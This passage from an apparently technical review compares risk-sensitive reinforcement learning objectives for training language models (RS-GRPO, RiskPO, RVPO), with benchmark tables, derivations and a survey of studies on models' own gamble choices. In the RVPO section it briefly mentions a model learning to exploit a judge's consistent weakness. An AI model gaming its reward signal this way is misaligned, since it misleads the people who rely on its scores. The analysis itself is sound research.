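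Their mathematics experiments do not test this escape directly. Every correct answer earns a reward of 1, so a common correct answer can still crowd out a rare one. In these experiments, $\beta$ affects training only by changing how much weight each question gets.

They trained five models in groups of 16 and tested them on six mathematical benchmarks. Their "GRPO" baseline uses mean-centered advantages, so the comparison does not involve the standard deviation. The table gives averages over the benchmarks for $\beta = 2$.

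| Model and training set | Pass@1, baseline | Pass@1, RS-GRPO | Pass@32, baseline | Pass@32, RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6% | 28.6% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 24.5% | 26.4% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 23.7% | 24.8% | 41.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 27.7% | 30.3% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

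The gains in pass@32 were larger and more consistent than those in single-answer accuracy (pass@1). Methods that optimize pass@k directly did better on pass@32 in some settings. One reached 51.0% pass@32 with the 7B model on DeepMath, but its pass@1 was 26.2%, slightly below the baseline's.

RS-GRPO lowered accuracy on some easy questions. About 3% of the benchmark questions went from always solved under the baseline to solved only most of the time under RS-GRPO, while 1% moved the other way. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark than the others, the 1.5B model's pass@1 fell by 2.1 points. Training reward also rose more slowly with larger $\beta$. Jiang and colleagues tried starting with a high $\beta$ and lowering it, and setting $\beta$ by each prompt's difficulty, but neither gave better single-answer accuracy than a constant $\beta$ of 2.

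None of these runs included a reward with a rare large loss, and a risk-seeking objective gives such losses almost no weight. At $\beta = 2$, the disaster-prone answer from the earlier example has a value of 0.595, more than the safe answer's 0.5. RS-GRPO would therefore correct normalization's bias against long shots, but it would still give rare disasters too little weight.

### Avoiding risk over bundles of questions

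In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue for the opposite attitude. They score *bundles* of five questions, with one answer to each, so a bundle earns between 0 and 5 points. Their objective uses quantiles of these scores. The *value-at-risk* at level $\alpha$ is the highest score in the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes, and the *conditional value-at-risk* is the average score in that share. If ten bundles score 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, the value-at-risk at 20% is 1 and the conditional value-at-risk is 0.5.

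RiskPO's objective, Mixed Value-at-Risk, gives the worst 20% of bundles a weight of 1.5, the middle 60% a weight of 1 and the best 20% no weight. Let $q_{\text{low}}$ and $q_{\text{high}}$ be the 20% and 80% quantiles, which the software updates during training. Every answer in a bundle with score $R$ receives the advantage

$$A(R) = \begin{cases} -1.5\,(q_{\text{low}} - R) - (q_{\text{high}} - q_{\text{low}}) & \text{if } R \le q_{\text{low}} \\ R - q_{\text{high}} & \text{if } q_{\text{low}} < R \le q_{\text{high}} \\ 0 & \text{if } R > q_{\text{high}} . \end{cases}$$

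The ten bundles above have quantiles of 1 and 3, which give these advantages:

| Bundle score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskPO advantage | −3.5 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score minus the mean of 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

RiskPO advantages are never positive, but this doesn't change the average update, because a constant shift acts as a baseline. The differences between advantages do affect it. A bundle's first correct answer raises the advantage by 1.5, the next two raise it by 1 each, and any more add nothing.

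Ren's team used RiskPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on DAPO-17k, with ten answers per question. The model's average pass@1 on six mathematical benchmarks was 46.7%, compared with 40.4% for GRPO, 40.0% for Dr. GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 questions each, account for 4.4 of the 6.2 points by which RiskPO led GRPO. RiskPO scored 33.3% on each test and GRPO 20.0%, a difference of only four questions per test. In separate training runs on easier mathematics, geometry and programming, the gains over GRPO were between 0.8 and 1.9 points.

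The team also tried a risk-seeking version that emphasized the highest-scoring bundles. It led in MATH accuracy for the first 50 steps but then stalled at about 54%, while the risk-averse version reached 56%. The risk-seeking policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell sharply, whereas the risk-averse policy's leveled off at about 0.2.

### Why both attitudes can favor hard questions

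Jiang's team recommends seeking risk to learn hard questions, while Ren's team recommends avoiding risk. The recommendations conflict less than they seem to because the teams treat different quantities as random.

| | RS-GRPO | RiskPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random quantity | Reward of one answer to a given prompt | Total score of a bundle of questions |
| Attitude toward it | Risk-seeking | Risk-averse |
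| What gets more weight | Groups with few correct answers | Bundles with low scores |
| What gets less weight | Groups with many correct answers | Bundles with high scores |

An objective that is risk-seeking over the answers to one prompt is risk-averse across prompts. With right-or-wrong rewards, the RS-GRPO objective for a prompt is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + p\,(e^\beta - 1)\big)$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. For positive $\beta$, this function flattens as $p$ rises. At $\beta = 2$, a policy that solves each of two questions half the time scores 0.72 on average, while one that always solves the first and never the second scores 0.5. A negative $\beta$ would reverse this preference and give easy questions more weight. "Risk-averse" training is therefore ambiguous unless the trainer specifies whether the risk is over answers to one prompt or across prompts.

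In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) train models on preferences between pairs of answers. Their loss has separate risk measures for prompts, sampled responses, groups such as annotators, and the opposing policy whose answers serve as comparisons. In their setup, the risk measures for prompts and responses affect only the course of training, while those for groups and the opposing policy also change the policy at which training settles.

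RiskPO's emphasis on hard questions is weaker than its objective suggests. Let $S$ be the number of correct answers to the other four questions in a bundle. If the quantiles are held fixed, a question with success rate $p_x$ contributes an average update proportional to

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[A(S+1)] - \mathbb{E}[A(S)]\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_x .$$

The factor in front depends only on the other questions, which RiskPO draws at random, so it is the same for easy and hard questions. In the example, where the average success rate is 40%, the factor is 0.89. Averaged over the training set, the update therefore points along the gradient of average success, as it does with a mean-centered advantage.

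Each of the five answers in a bundle comes from a randomly drawn question, so its chance of being right is the average success rate. A policy that solves every question half the time therefore produces the same distribution of bundle scores as one that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. Any risk measure applied to those scores gives the two policies the same value, whereas RS-GRPO can distinguish them.

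This calculation is not in Ren and colleagues' paper, and it covers only the average update before clipping. It suggests that the reported gains come from other parts of RiskPO, which gives nonzero advantages to questions whose answers are all wrong, uses no positive advantages, and clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The ablations are consistent with this, since accuracy on MATH and GSM8K averaged 65.8% with bundles of one question, below GRPO's 66.6%, and 68.3% with bundles of five. The experiments do not include bundles scored by their plain average, which would show how much the risk measure contributes.

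Ren and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for a real effect on hard questions. They prove that risk-averse advantages preserve more entropy than mean-centered ones, but the proof treats the reward of a single output as continuous instead of analyzing bundles of right-or-wrong answers. They also report training curves in which RiskPO and GRPO had almost the same mean reward, but RiskPO did better on the lower tail. For randomly drawn bundles, equal average success implies equal tails, so this gap needs a different explanation, such as how the team computed the curves.

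The teams' entropy results also differ. Jiang's team found the lowest entropy at $\beta = 0$, while Ren's team saw entropy collapse under the risk-seeking version. These results don't contradict each other, because the teams' methods apply risk-seeking to different quantities.

### Penalizing uneven scores on several criteria

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, deal with answers that receive several scores, such as one for accuracy and another for safety. If a trainer adds the scores, a high one can make up for a failure. Reward-Variance Policy Optimization (RVPO) normalizes each reward within the group, as GDPO does, but replaces the average of the normalized rewards with a soft minimum. If answer $i$ has normalized rewards $Z_1, \dots, Z_M$, its advantage is

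$$A_i = -\frac{1}{k}\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-k Z_j}\right) \approx \bar Z - \frac{k}{2}\,\text{Var}(Z) .$$

This is exponential utility with a negative coefficient, applied across criteria. For small $k$ it is close to the mean $\bar Z$ minus a penalty for variance, and for large $k$ it approaches the lowest score. In the group of four below, two answers are correct and two are safe, so every normalized reward is +1 or −1.

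| Answer | Average | RVPO, k = 1 | RVPO, k = 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and safe | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Correct but unsafe | 0 | −0.43 | −0.66 | −1 |
| Wrong but safe | 0 | −0.43 | −0.66 | −1 |
| Wrong and unsafe | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A final step subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation.

The variance in RVPO is among the different scores given to one finished answer, so it involves no chance. Penalizing it discourages answers with uneven scores but does not discourage gambling. RVPO also still divides by the standard deviation within each group, so it does not restore the scale of the reward differences, which normalization removes.

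In the main experiments, Montero's team trained Qwen2.5 models on 20,000 medical prompts, each with 5 to 17 criteria that a judge model marked as met or not met. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions. They ran every method with five random seeds and evaluated six checkpoints per run. Below, "GRPO" means GRPO with a single weighted sum of the criteria as the reward.

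| Model size | Checkpoint | GRPO | GDPO | RVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Best | 0.179 | 0.178 | 0.180 |
| 3B | Final | 0.064 | 0.111 | 0.154 |
| 7B | Best | 0.213 | 0.192 | 0.214 |
| 7B | Final | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.152 |
| 14B | Best | 0.232 | 0.207 | 0.254 |
| 14B | Final | 0.039 | 0.042 | 0.217 |

At the best checkpoint, RVPO barely differs from GRPO except at 14B. Its clearest benefit is that performance declines much less late in training. GRPO with a single overall grade from the judge is simpler and did about as well at 7B, finishing at 0.160. In a tool-calling test with only two rewards, RVPO learned the required format faster, but its final accuracy was about the same as the other methods'.

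In single runs at 7B, RVPO scored higher than GDPO on accuracy, completeness and attention to context, but somewhat lower on communication quality and instruction following. Its final score is also sensitive to $k$. The score was 0.204 in one run that raised $k$ from 0.5 to 2 during training, and zero when $k$ started at 1 instead of 0.5. The team chose $k$ on the medical task itself, which probably inflates the 7B results somewhat.

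A soft minimum can also amplify scoring errors, because a criterion with a low score gets more influence even if the judge scored it wrongly. Montero and colleagues randomly flipped half of the judge's marks on one criterion. That criterion's weight rose to 1.19 times an equal share under RVPO and 2.10 times under a strict minimum. HealthBench scores did not change detectably. The test used independent errors, so it does not cover a judge with a consistent weakness that the model could learn to exploit.

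### Forecasts under a risk-seeking objective

None of the three teams measured calibration. For RS-GRPO, the algebra gives a reason to do so before training forecasters. Consider the setup of the gene experiments, where all forecasts in a group share one outcome and earn the logarithmic score. If the event has chance $c$ and the policy's forecasts $f$ vary from answer to answer, then with large groups RS-GRPO maximizes

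$$\frac{c}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[f^{\beta}\big] + \frac{1-c}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[(1-f)^{\beta}\big] .$$

For positive $\beta$ below 1, the best policy always states the true chance. At $\beta = 1$, only the policy's average forecast matters. At $\beta = 2$, the value that worked best in mathematics, the best policy for a 70% event answers 100% in 70% of its responses and 0% in the rest. This policy scores −0.31, compared with −0.61 for always answering 70%. It scores higher because the objective rewards a group in which some answers score very well, and a mixture of extreme forecasts ensures that some do whether or not the event happens.

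The average of many such forecasts would still be 70%, but a user who reads one would see complete certainty. This prediction is untested. The failure would differ from the one caused by the standard deviation, which pushes all the forecasts toward the same extreme.

### Language models' own choices between gambles

A rule's attitude toward reward need not become the trained model's attitude toward a user's money. Several studies have measured the latter.

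Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by an expected return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, both in percent. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers then fitted each model's choices to the utility

$$\mu - b\,(s^2 + \mu^2) ,$$

where a positive $b$ means aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with $b$ between 0.003 for Qwen3-8B and 0.011 for Ministral-3-8B. Offered a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%, or a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, the fitted utilities imply that Qwen would take the first and Ministral the second.

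The models ranked investments consistently and never favored one with both a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative. However, when the two options were identical, most of the models favored one position in the list, and adding a clearly inferior third option changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two.

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six models a standard questionnaire on financial risk, and all of them scored as average. The models differed more in their choices between lotteries. The best-fitting utility function predicted 94% of the choices made by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60% of those made by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. A single label such as "risk-averse" may therefore describe some reasoning models poorly.

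Both teams also changed these preferences by fine-tuning. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama-3.1-8B to be nearly risk-neutral and to be more risk-averse, and its choices closely matched both targets. Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example choices, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected options. After DPO, the models agreed with the target utility on 85% to 98% of new lotteries. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not work.

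On a second questionnaire, models trained on financial lotteries changed their answers about financial risks much more than their answers about health, ethics, recreation or social life. Since even direct training on gambles had such a narrow effect, a slight bias in how training weights mathematics answers seems less likely to affect a model's advice on insurance.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) compared two other ways of instilling a risk attitude: training on demonstrations and training on constitutions, which are written descriptions of the intended character. Training on constitutions shifted models' answers to questions about risk attitudes far more. For the Gemma models, the comparison is unreliable because the demonstration-trained versions often ran out of tokens before naming an option.

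The most relevant evidence on reinforcement learning comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compared the risky choices of conversational and reasoning models. The researchers examined checkpoints of open models after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. They found no systematic effect of DPO or reinforcement learning and suggest that supervised fine-tuning causes most of the difference between the two kinds of model. This counts against a large effect of reinforcement learning on risky choices, but the study did not vary the advantage formula.

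*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) applied GRPO to gambles, rewarding a model for predicting what people chose, and compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning. The trained model's accuracy at predicting human choices does not show which gambles it would choose itself.

None of these studies compares GRPO with RLOO on a model's own choices. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same lotteries, one with each estimator, and then offer both copies new gambles, including some unrelated to finance. The reward would have to be the payoff drawn from the chosen lottery. If the trainer rewarded each option's expected payoff instead, a choice between two options would have only two reward levels, and both estimators would favor the better option. With drawn payoffs and groups of two, the algebra implies that the GRPO copy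 will learn to pick the option that more often beats the other, while the RLOO copy will learn to pick the one with the higher average payoff.
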